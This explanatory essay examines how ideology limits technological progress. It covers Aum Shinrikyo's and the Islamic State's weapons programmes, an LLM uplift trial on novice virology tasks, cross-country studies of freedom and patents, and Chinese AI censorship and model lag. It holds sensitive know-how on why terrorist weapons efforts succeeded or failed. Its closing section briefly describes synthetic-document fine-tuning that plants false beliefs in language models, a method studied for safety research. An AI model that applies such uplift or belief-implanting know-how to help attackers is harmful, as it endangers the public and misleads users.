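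Aum had evidence that the toxin did not work. Members tested the liquid on mice, which showed no ill effects, yet the group went on to spray large amounts of it. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. CNAS reports that leaders exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara, much as Chinese officials had exaggerated harvests to please their superiors. The Chinese officials acted mainly out of fear, whereas Aum's leaders were also competing for the approval of a man they believed to be holy.

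Asahara eventually decided that the American government had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. The theory was paranoid, but he was right that biological weapons were harder to make than he had thought.

### Tacit knowledge and the nerve gas

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, concluded that the biological work failed largely for lack of tacit knowledge. He said that biologists need "a hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, while a properly trained chemist can follow written instructions. Aum's chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had done doctoral studies in virology but had little experience of growing bacteria. Its chief chemist was much better trained for his task, with a master's degree in organic chemistry.

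A company in Aum's position would have hired a bacteriologist, but Danzig and colleagues note that secrecy limited the sect's access to skills, since each outsider it consulted might go to the police. It had to choose its experts from the few people it trusted with a murder plot, and Endo was the best biologist among them. Any secret group has this problem, whatever it believes, but fanaticism made it worse for Aum because it led to aims so extreme that few outside experts would knowingly have helped.

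The chemical programme produced sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists discovered in 1938. In June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto to kill judges hearing a case involving the sect. According to Fox News' *Study*, the wind shifted, the judges survived and eight people in a nearby building died. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

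Asahara had wanted to kill far more people. Tricycle reports that he had hoped to make 70 tons of sarin and release it over Tokyo from a helicopter in November, which he thought would start a third world war. The sect improvised the subway attack when it learned that the police were about to raid it. The police raided it two days later anyway. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the police arrested Asahara in May, and 80 to 90 per cent of members left.

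The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* argues that with a little more time or luck the sect could have killed tens of thousands of people. Aum could certainly have carried out a worse attack than the one on the subway, but it probably needed more than a little extra time. Its large sarin factory never reached full production, and it never learned to spread any of its weapons accurately.

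### What held Aum back

Aum's chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, beliefs and budget, so doctrine alone cannot explain why only the chemists succeeded. The difference in skills is a better explanation. In 2001, anthrax posted to American journalists and senators killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades. A scientific review found the laboratory evidence against him less conclusive than the FBI had claimed, but if the FBI was right, one experienced scientist made a lethal biological weapon, which Aum had failed to do despite its wealth.

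Police pressure explains Aum's problems with sarin better than its failures with biological weapons. In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but Aum was alarmed and dismantled its laboratories. After a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that traces of sarin had been found near its main compound, Aum destroyed most of its stock and had to make the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry. No comparable interruption explains why the anthrax of 1993 was harmless.

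Fanaticism still harmed the programme. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that a paranoid and sometimes violent group is poorly suited to the scientific judgement such work requires. The test on mice supports this argument, since a sceptical manager could have stopped the spraying after it and asked what was wrong.

But fanaticism also kept the programme going. Danzig and colleagues consider persistence the key to Aum's success with sarin, which came after years of failures and accidents. A criminal gang that wanted money would probably have given up in 1990. The sect's devotion made it slow to admit mistakes but willing to keep trying, which was often enough when the problem was one that trained chemists could solve.

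### The Islamic State's chemical weapons

The Islamic State had advantages that Aum lacked. When it captured Mosul in June 2014, it took over a large university with laboratories, equipment and stores of chemicals. It also governed millions of people, so its specialists did not have to work in hiding. It compartmentalised too, closing departments such as philosophy and fine arts while using the university's laboratories for weapons work.

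Some of the Islamic State's expertise came from Saddam Hussein's secular dictatorship. An engineer known as Abu Malik had worked on Iraq's chemical weapons before joining the jihadists. In UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, a UN investigator describes the Islamic State's programme as the culmination of nearly two decades of experimentation.

Even so, the results were poor. *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a summary by UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes, says the Islamic State developed at least eight toxic substances but turned only two into working weapons. Its members tested some of the others on prisoners. They also considered anthrax, but there is no sign that they got far with it.

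The Islamic State mainly used chlorine and sulphur mustard, which armies had used in the First World War. On 8 March 2016 it fired at least 27 rockets containing mustard at Taza Khurmatu, a small town in northern Iraq. Two children died, and thousands of people sought treatment. UNITAD thinks the group may have used chemical weapons in Iraq at least 12 more times. The United Nations' *Syria's Full Cooperation Essential to Closing Chemical Weapons File* reports that international inspectors also found evidence of a mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. These attacks caused great suffering but killed far fewer people than the group's guns and ordinary bombs.

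The Islamic State's leadership authorised the attacks and paid bonuses to units that carried them out, so a lack of interest at the top does not explain this. Military pressure probably mattered more than it had for Aum. A programme that depends on a handful of experts can't easily replace them. An airstrike killed Abu Malik in January 2015, and American forces captured another senior figure in the programme early in 2016.

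### Mortars, rockets and drones

The same leadership also ran an arms industry. In late 2016 Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, visited six of the Islamic State's workshops near Mosul as the Iraqi army advanced. It estimated their output at tens of thousands of munitions. Its executive director, James Bevan, told von Hein in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented* that the workshops mostly made mortar bombs, along with at least two types of rocket, and that the quality was far beyond what he had seen from other insurgents. The Cipher Brief's *ISIS is Producing Weapons Like an Industrial State* describes a central bureaucracy that checked quality, kept inventories and forecast production.

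Bombing and fighting did not quickly stop this production. Bangor Daily News' *ISIS becoming more sophisticated in weapons production, report finds* (2016) reports that investigators found mortar rounds made in October 2016, after the assault on the city had begun. Many Iraqis could work metal, so the group could replace a machinist or a workshop much more easily than a weapons chemist.

The Islamic State also modified small commercial drones to drop explosives. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, said in 2017 that drones had nearly halted the Iraqi advance on Mosul for a day. The manufacturers had already solved the hard problems of flight and control, so the group got recent technology without doing the research.

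Mortar makers also learned quickly whether their weapons worked. A bad mortar bomb fails within seconds of firing, in front of people whose lives depend on it, and repeated failures are hard to blame on the weather. Aum's biologists had no such test in the field, because their attacks had no apparent effect and they could attribute this to the wind, the sprayer or the strain.

Doctrine seems to have had little effect on the Islamic State's workshops. An internal text quoted by HSToday called for arms factories so that dealers could not cut the group off, a practical motive that any government under an arms embargo might share. Doctrine did affect how the leaders used the weapons, as when they defended Dabiq because of a prophecy. The Islamic State showed that a fanatical group can organise the production of old weapons well if it holds territory where the necessary skills are common, but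 it did not reach the technological frontier.

### Whether AI removes the limit

If Aum's biologists failed mainly because they lacked skill, an AI system that could teach them might have made them much more dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The participants worked without teachers for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

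The trial's main comparison found no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

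Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the group with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent in the group without it, though this difference could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

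The trial only partly supports Danzig's argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Yet more than half of the people without AI managed to grow the cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. People struggled more with assembling DNA, and the models often gave them wrong information about it. Better models could correct such mistakes even if they could not teach manual technique.

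Developers have released considerably stronger models since the trial, and Hong and colleagues mention newer systems for biologists that make fewer errors. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A real group would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. But the trial's participants were beginners with eight weeks, while Aum had years, money and a virologist. Someone with Endo's training could spot more of a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so he might gain more from it than a beginner would.

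AI could also make secrecy easier, because a sect could consult a model without trusting another person. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse to answer and may notice the pattern of questions, but it has no such control over an open-weight model that the sect has downloaded.

Better advice would not have solved all of Aum's problems. Endo could have learned from a model that his toxin did not work, but the tests on mice had already given him good reason to think so. Asahara would still have needed followers who were willing to bring him bad news.

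## Comparisons across countries of regime type, dogma and innovation

Lysenko, the Soviet bomb and Aum Shinrikyo are famous because they were extreme, so they may not show how dogma usually affects a country's technology. Economists have compared more than a hundred countries at a time, including many dictatorships that never banned a science or tested a nuclear bomb. These comparisons can show whether freer countries invent more on average, but they are much worse at showing why, and hardly any of them measure dogma itself.

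### Measuring invention and dogma

Most researchers measure innovation by counting patents, because governments have kept records of them for over a century. But a patent on a bottle top counts as much as one on a new drug, so some researchers also count how often later patents cite each one. Secret weapons such as the Soviet atomic bomb and the rocket that launched Sputnik add almost nothing to either count. Counting important new products, as János Kornai did for civilian goods, avoids trivial patents, but the result depends on who draws up the list.

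Comparisons also depend on which patent office supplies the figures. A government can raise the number of patents filed at home by paying people to file them. Patents granted in the United States have all passed the same office's examination, but they leave out inventions that nobody hoped to sell there. Relying on them therefore probably makes countries under American sanctions look less inventive than they are.

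Researchers have ratings for democracy, press freedom, academic freedom and religious belief, but no accepted rating for dogma. Democracy scores are a poor substitute because they place Stalin's regime close to a military dictatorship with little ideology.

Even a good score would not rule out reverse causation. An inventive country may become freer because its educated citizens demand it, and a failing government may turn to repression. Researchers often address this with difference-in-differences, in which they measure how a country changed after it became a democracy and subtract the change over the same years in countries that kept their old regime. This works badly if something else changed at the same time, as when Eastern Europe gave up one-party rule and central planning together around 1990.

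### Democracy, patents and growth

*Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) applied difference-in-differences to 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. It found that democracies produced more innovation than autocracies, but that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality. Democracies may therefore lead because of wealth, schooling or other advantages they already had. The method could also miss a slow effect, since a child who starts school under a new democracy may not patent anything for twenty-five years.

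Other researchers disagree. *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues, used patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) cites it as finding that democracy promotes innovation.

Yoon and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results by measuring censorship separately from democracy. They studied 121 countries from 2000 to 2010, counted the patents the United States granted to each, and used a press freedom index to measure how easily people could find and exchange information. Democracies had a freer press, and countries with a freer press obtained more patents. They estimate that if a country like Morocco changed from a fairly clear autocracy to a fairly clear democracy, its patents would rise by about 7 per cent through indirect effects,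 almost all of it through freer information.

That 7 per cent is only the indirect part of democracy's effect. In a supplementary analysis by the same researchers, democracy was otherwise associated with fewer patents, and this negative part was more than six times as large as the indirect gain. The total was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. Their results suggest that censorship hurts inventors a little but give no reason to think that elections help them.

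The best-known evidence that democracy helps an economy is *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), which estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's output per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology account, relayed in Democracy Digest's *Democracy fosters economic growth (but democratization is no walk in the park)*, puts the period at 25 years, which would mean about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

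Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between countries and for each economy's recent path, since a slump can itself bring down a dictator. They got similar results using regional waves of democratisation as an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes a country towards democracy but affects its economy in no other way. A wave may not meet that condition, because neighbours that become democratic may also open their markets or stop fighting. But the true gain could be larger than 20 per cent. Martinez's comparison of reported growth with night-time lights suggests that autocracies tend to exaggerate their growth, and a country that stops exaggerating when it becomes democratic will seem to grow more slowly.

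This growth may have little to do with the technological frontier. Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues attribute it mainly to greater investment in capital, schooling and health, and Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies also abolish favours that dictators granted their cronies. A poor country can become 20 per cent richer in these ways with machines that other countries invented decades ago. The estimate also covers autocracy rather than dogma, because the researchers classify each country only as a democracy or not.

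### Academic freedom

Academic freedom is closer to the opposite of dogma, since a government that enforces a doctrine has to control what professors teach. It is still an imperfect measure, because a dictator without a doctrine may also police campuses to prevent protests. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) used an index for which more than 2,000 country experts rated how freely scholars could choose their research, exchange findings and criticise the government, how independent universities were, and how free campuses were from surveillance.

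The data cover 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. When academic freedom in a country rose by one standard deviation, about a third of the index's range, patent applications were 41 per cent higher two years later. Citations to its patents were 29 per cent higher after five years, after adjusting for the number of patents. The effect on applications varied greatly with how much a country patented.

| Countries included | Change in patent applications when academic freedom rises by one standard deviation |
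|---|---|
| All 157 | +41% |
| The 25 with most applications | +115% |
| The 50 with most applications | +55% |
| The 75 with most applications | +49% |
| The other 82 | −6% |

This pattern makes sense if academic freedom helps only countries that already have laboratories and trained researchers. It could also be partly an artefact, because choosing the countries that ended up with the most patents favours places such as South Korea, which became freer, richer and more inventive over the same decades. The overall estimate fell from 41 to 32 per cent in an analysis that controlled for income, population and migration and used a smaller sample.

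The test for causation is weak. Audretsch and colleagues used a country's past level of democracy as an instrumental variable for its academic freedom. This works only if democracy affects patents solely through academic freedom. To support this assumption, they cite Gao and colleagues' finding that democracy has no direct effect on patents. But if democracy increased academic freedom, and academic freedom greatly increased patents, then countries that became democracies should have produced more patents, which Gao and colleagues did not find. Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between democracy and innovation remains in dispute.

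The ratings may also be biased, because experts gave most of them long after the event, and an expert who knows that a country's science collapsed may remember its universities as less free. The estimated effect also seems too large. Brazil's score fell by 0.56 between 2011 and 2021, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate implies that this would cut Brazil's patent applications by about 45 per cent, which is hard to believe because the country's laboratories stayed open.

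A one-standard-deviation increase in freedom to choose research and teaching was associated with 45 per cent more patent applications, compared with 18 per cent more for freedom to criticise the government. A regime that compartmentalised, silencing its professors on politics but leaving their research alone, might therefore lose only a modest amount of innovation. But the two freedoms usually rise and fall together, so the data can't separate them well, and the researchers draw no conclusion about which matters more.

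### Religious belief and patents

*Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2022) comes closer to measuring doctrine. It compares patents per person with surveys from 1980 to 2010 that asked people in many countries whether they were religious, believed in God and attended services. The comparison controls for income, population, higher education, patent law, foreign investment and religious freedom. Where the share of people who called themselves religious was 10 percentage points higher, residents filed about 21 per cent fewer patents per head. American states showed the same pattern, although they share a national government and a patent office.

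The researchers do not claim to have shown causation. Prosperity and education could both weaken religion and increase invention, and statistical controls for them are never complete. Dogmatic regimes are also defined by what they punish, but the surveys measure what ordinary people believe, which can be completely different. In formerly communist countries, religiosity had no detectable link with patents. Communist governments had suppressed religion while enforcing their own doctrine, so measuring dogma by religiosity would make Stalin's Soviet Union look less dogmatic than the United States.

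Bénabou and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a government decides what to censor. Discoveries arrive at random, and each one that spreads raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Some also contradict the dominant religion and weaken people's belief by another fixed percentage. The government can fund an apparatus that blocks these discoveries, and is more likely to do so if its power rests on believers. A church can instead spend resources on reinterpreting its doctrine so that the discovery no longer weakens belief.

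A society in the model tends to settle into one of three conditions, depending on where it starts. Religion declines while science advances freely, science stagnates under a protected faith, or religion and science coexist because the church keeps adapting. The researchers say the model also applies to ideologies such as communism and Nazism. If so, a dogmatic regime can also escape the harm its doctrine does by revising it. The Soviet Communist Party did something like this when it accepted cybernetics.

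### Catholic schools in France

Nineteenth-century France offers a better test, because its regions differed in devotion but had the same national government. In *Devotion and Development*, Squicciarini (2019) measured local devotion by the share of priests who refused in 1791 to swear loyalty to the revolutionary government's reform of the Church. Priests' decisions largely followed their communities' attitudes. About 98 per cent of the population was Catholic, so she was comparing more and less devout Catholics.

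Before 1870, devout areas did no worse economically than others. Then industry began to need workers who could install and maintain complicated machines, and the state added technical subjects to primary schooling. The Church opposed this programme. Devout areas adopted it more slowly, favoured Catholic schools and fell behind in industry. An increase from few Catholic schools (the 10th percentile) to many (the 90th) lowered the share of an area's workers in industry by 6.2 percentage points. The average share was 28 per cent. The effect was strongest 10 to 15 years later, when the pupils had started work.

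That delay is good evidence against reverse causation, especially since a lack of industry did not predict which schools an area would later have. Catholic and secular schools also had similar attendance and funding, which suggests that what they taught made the difference. The result also held when Squicciarini used outbreaks of plague during the Reformation, which seem to have weakened loyalty to the Church in some places. The title of *Devotion or Deprivation*, a 2021 working paper, raises the rival explanation that poverty did the harm. The areas' similar performance before 1870 only partly rules it out.

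If Squicciarini is right, doctrine can hold back a region even without a dictator or central planner, but only once the economy needs the knowledge that the doctrine excludes. On her account, the same belief did almost no economic harm in 1850 but considerable harm in 1900. However, her evidence is about whether areas adopted existing technology, and France as a whole was among the world's leading inventors at the time.

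### The Islamic world

Claims about whole civilisations over many centuries are much less certain. In the early Middle Ages the Islamic world led in several sciences. Squicciarini cites research by the economist Eric Chaney, who documents a decline in scientific production there in the 12th century and suggests that new institutions had begun to reward religious learning more than science. The decline started before the Mongols destroyed Baghdad in 1258, so that popular explanation can't be the original cause. Earlier wars and political divisions could still be, and any count of medieval books depends on which ones survived.

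Bénabou and colleagues add the Ottoman ban on printing in 1515 and modern figures. They cite a count in which 46 Muslim countries together produced 1.17 per cent of the world's scientific literature, less than Spain's 1.48 per cent. Many of those countries are poor, but Bénabou and colleagues also cite a 2015 report that found Muslim countries behind others of similar income on most measures of science. That report came nine centuries after the decline Chaney describes, and colonial rule, wars, oil and bad government in the intervening period could also have held science back. Doctrine may have had a continuous effect, but these comparisons can't isolate it.

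### China

China is the hardest case to explain if advanced technology requires free inquiry. Audretsch and colleagues list it among the 25 countries with the strongest science, based largely on how often its papers are cited, and among the few that file the most patents. Yet its academic freedom score in 2021 was below 0.25, in the same range as Iran's, and had fallen by 0.12 in ten years. Since 2013, every university department has been required to have a leader appointed by the Communist Party. Yoon and colleagues name China and Vietnam as authoritarian countries that have rapidly become innovative, and attribute their progress to governments that direct researchers and money towards national priorities.

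The quality of inventions is harder to judge than their number. Officials can raise the number of patent applications by rewarding people for filing, whatever the ideas are worth. Citations only partly solve this problem. Audretsch and colleagues counted citations from patents of every country, so large numbers of Chinese patents that cited one another would raise China's score. Citation counts for papers have a similar weakness if scientists mostly cite their compatriots. These problems are not a reason to dismiss China's rise, since its firms sell advanced products to foreign customers who do not care how many patents the makers hold.

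A better explanation is that China became much less dogmatic after Mao's death in 1976 while remaining an autocracy. His successors sent students abroad, and from 1978 they let markets and private firms grow. The party still punishes people who challenge its monopoly of power, but it stopped telling biologists and engineers what to conclude. This is close to a comparison in which only dogma differs, and science did far better under the less dogmatic leaders. But they also relaxed central planning and ended China's isolation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dropping doctrine.

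China's size also matters, because it has about four times as many people as the United States. As a hypothetical illustration, if the two countries were equally rich and well educated but political control reduced China's inventions per person by 30 per cent, China would still produce about 2.8 times as many inventions as the United States. Merton's ratio of achievement to potential would be low, but a rival government would care about the total number of inventions.

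Much of China's progress since 1978 has also been catching up, which requires less freedom than developing new technology first. That explanation weakens in each field where Chinese firms take the lead. If they keep leading for decades while academic freedom declines, it will be hard to argue that staying at the technological frontier requires free universities, though it might still require a government that doesn't interfere with most of science.

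### Political interference in democracies

Elected governments also interfere with research. Between 2011 and 2021, the academic freedom score fell by 0.56 in Brazil, 0.43 in Turkey, 0.39 in India, 0.15 in the United States and 0.13 in Britain. Of the 25 countries with the strongest science, only South Korea clearly improved, and the average returned to about its 1985 level.

Bénabou and colleagues give examples from the United States, where religious voters have strongly influenced policy. President George W. Bush severely restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research for eight years, on openly religious grounds, while Iran's theocracy allowed such research. In 2012 North Carolina banned state agencies from basing coastal policy on scientific predictions of rising seas.

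These measures did less damage than the Soviet ban on genetics because American scientists had other sources of support. Bush's rule covered only federal money, so private donors and individual states could still fund the research. When the Trump administration asked Congress to cut basic research by 13 per cent in its 2018 budget, the responsible House committee rejected some of the cuts and instead froze or slightly raised the budgets of the agencies concerned. A democratic government that interferes in science can do lasting harm if it controls the money for long enough, but it usually has to overcome opposition from other institutions first.

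### The size of the effect

Democracy has no consistent effect on patents in these studies. Academic freedom probably increases innovation in countries that already do a lot of research, with a large improvement in freedom perhaps adding some tens of per cent, but the evidence that it causes the increase is weak. Nobody has estimated the average effect of dogma separately from the effects of autocracy, central planning and poverty. The data fit reasonably well with a moderate average reduction in innovation, and also with almost no reduction in most countries and a very large one in a few.

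Such an average is a poor guide to whether a regime can build one particular weapon or machine, because a priority project does not rely on average laboratories. A country that produces a third fewer inventions could still build a bomb if it can find a few thousand good physicists.

A national average can also hide a disaster in one field. Stalin's ban on genetics would hardly have changed the number of Soviet patents, most of which had nothing to do with heredity. The effect on a single project depends on whether the doctrine reaches the science behind it, which none of the national scores measure.

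## Building AI under ideological control in China and elsewhere

The Chinese Communist Party now leaves most engineers alone, but it tells AI companies what their chatbots may say. Doctrine affects chatbots more directly than it affected bombs or rockets, because users can ask chatbots about the party. China is authoritarian and enforces an official ideology, though few people would call its government fanatical today. It is still the nearest current test of whether ideological control slows AI, because its companies are the American companies' closest rivals.

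### The rules and how companies follow them

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, according to the law firm White & Case. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids them to generate illegal content, which includes calls to overthrow the socialist system. The first draft would have required a government review of every model. The Decoder reported that the final version required reviews only for services offered to the public.

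The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. This exemption gives compartmentalisation a legal basis, since a research institute can work with a model that does not conform to the doctrine.

A technical standard published in February 2024 sets out what companies must do before releasing a chatbot. They must check at least 4,000 samples of their training data and keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. In 2025 the government turned this into a national standard and began requiring companies to label AI-generated content.

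Companies can remove forbidden material from the training data, then train the model to give approved answers or change the subject. They also run separate filters on what users ask and what the model writes. In early 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw it write answers on sensitive subjects and then delete them. These filters run on the company's servers, so people who download an open-weight model get only the censorship trained into it.

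Compliance takes time. The Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), quoted an employee whose company failed its first official test without learning exactly why. The company passed on its second attempt, but the process took months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Several organisations have estimated how many months Chinese models are behind the best American ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking skill. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five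 fields, including mathematics and programming (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer comparison of hacking skill.

| Date | Evaluator | Models tested | Field | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
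| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek's own figures made V4 Pro look as good as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI, which also used unpublished tests, found it similar to one released eight months earlier. V4 Pro and the best American model both scored 96 per cent on a published mathematics contest, but on a private programming test V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and the American model 78. Publishing flattering results makes estimates based on public tests less reliable, but companies everywhere like to do it, so it is not a sign of dictatorship.

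The gap also seems larger on long, difficult tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported how far models got in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3, then the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot, completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. China has therefore kept pace without taking the lead. The gap may now be growing. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months.

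### Chips, money and people

Chinese companies also have far fewer advanced chips, so the lag does not show that censorship slows AI. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, and its allies restrict sales of the machines that make them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, and researchers estimate that this alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind.

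Chinese companies have reduced the gap partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that distillation closes about half the gap, which would leave Chinese models about six and a half months behind. It gives the same figure for the actual lag, so none of the lag would be left to attribute to censorship. But these estimates are rough, and an error of a month or two could hide a real effect of censorship.

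Recent events also suggest that access to chips and distillation matters more than censorship. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and that Moonshot feared the time between its major releases would grow from six months to a year. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and most of the delay is still a forecast. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that measures against distillation would be felt sooner, but that losing computing power would do more harm to the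 next generation of models.

Private investment in AI is also much lower in China, at 12.4 billion dollars compared with 285.9 billion in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures leave out government spending, which matters more in China. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found a similar difference between companies, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

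Ideology could also drive researchers away, as it did in Germany. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. Qian says American companies attract researchers with computing power, more advanced work and pay about eight times as high. Some of these researchers may also prefer to live in a freer country, but nobody seems to have measured how many. The Stanford index reports that the movement of AI specialists to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, so fewer may be leaving China now.

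Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but a lack of computing power holds them back. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls, so it has an interest in saying this, but most other evidence supports the claim. Mistral, the leading French AI company, has more political freedom than its Chinese rivals, yet its models have generally scored below the best Chinese ones.

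### Police contracts and face recognition

Political control seems to have helped Chinese companies in one branch of AI, face recognition, which the police use to identify people on camera. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied these companies in *AI-tocracy*. According to ScienceBlog, they used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts.

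They found that police forces bought more face recognition software after local unrest, and that it helped reduce unrest. Weather that makes protests more likely led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought a lot of the software than it did elsewhere. Software bought by other government agencies had no such effect.

They then looked at what happened to firms after their first contract with police in an area of recent unrest. Two years later, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. The increase included both commercial and government products. Firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

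The firms had not been growing unusually fast before their police contracts, which suggests that police did not simply choose firms that were about to grow. Contracts with other agencies in the same areas led to less new software than police contracts did, so government money and connections cannot be the whole explanation. Beraja and colleagues suggest that firms benefit from government data, which they can also use to develop products for other customers. They found no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

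Beraja and colleagues count new software products, which they describe as mostly small inventions. Exports show that foreigners wanted the products, though possibly because they were cheap. The researchers do not claim that repression is the main reason for China's success in AI.

This is a benefit of autocracy more than of dogma. Marxism has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face, so the police and the engineers both wanted an accurate program. But the party wants chatbots to give some inaccurate answers. Police video is also not much help in training them. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, so Chinese companies train their models on largely the same Western material as American companies.

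### What censorship does to a model

If censoring a model on some subjects made it worse at others, the most censored models should do badly at mathematics or programming. In late 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with questions on subjects of which the Chinese government has a preferred account. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points, as many as those of the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Its answers in English matched 7 per cent.

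Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 per cent on a university mathematics contest, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5. It did worse than GPT-5 at programming and hacking, but the gap in computing power could explain that. DeepSeek's R1 also became more censored between January and May 2025, while its score on the same contest rose from 75 to 87.6 per cent. The extra training that improved the model could have hidden a small loss of ability from censorship, but a large loss seems unlikely.

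Removing the censorship tests this more directly. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 questions to make it answer factually about subjects that China censors. Perplexity, which was promoting its own product, reported in *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025) that the new version was about as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original. If censorship had badly damaged R1's reasoning, the retraining might have improved it, though damage done earlier in training could have survived.

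There is some evidence that the damage can spread to programming. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote in response to ordinary requests had serious security flaws. When the request said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent, although the location made no difference to the task. CrowdStrike did not establish the cause. An engineer who never mentioned a sensitive subject would not have seen this increase, so it is a much smaller handicap than being bad at programming in general.

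### Planting false beliefs

Censoring a model does not necessarily make it believe a doctrine. Researchers have tried to change what models believe by training them on many invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that all treat a false claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues described the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025).

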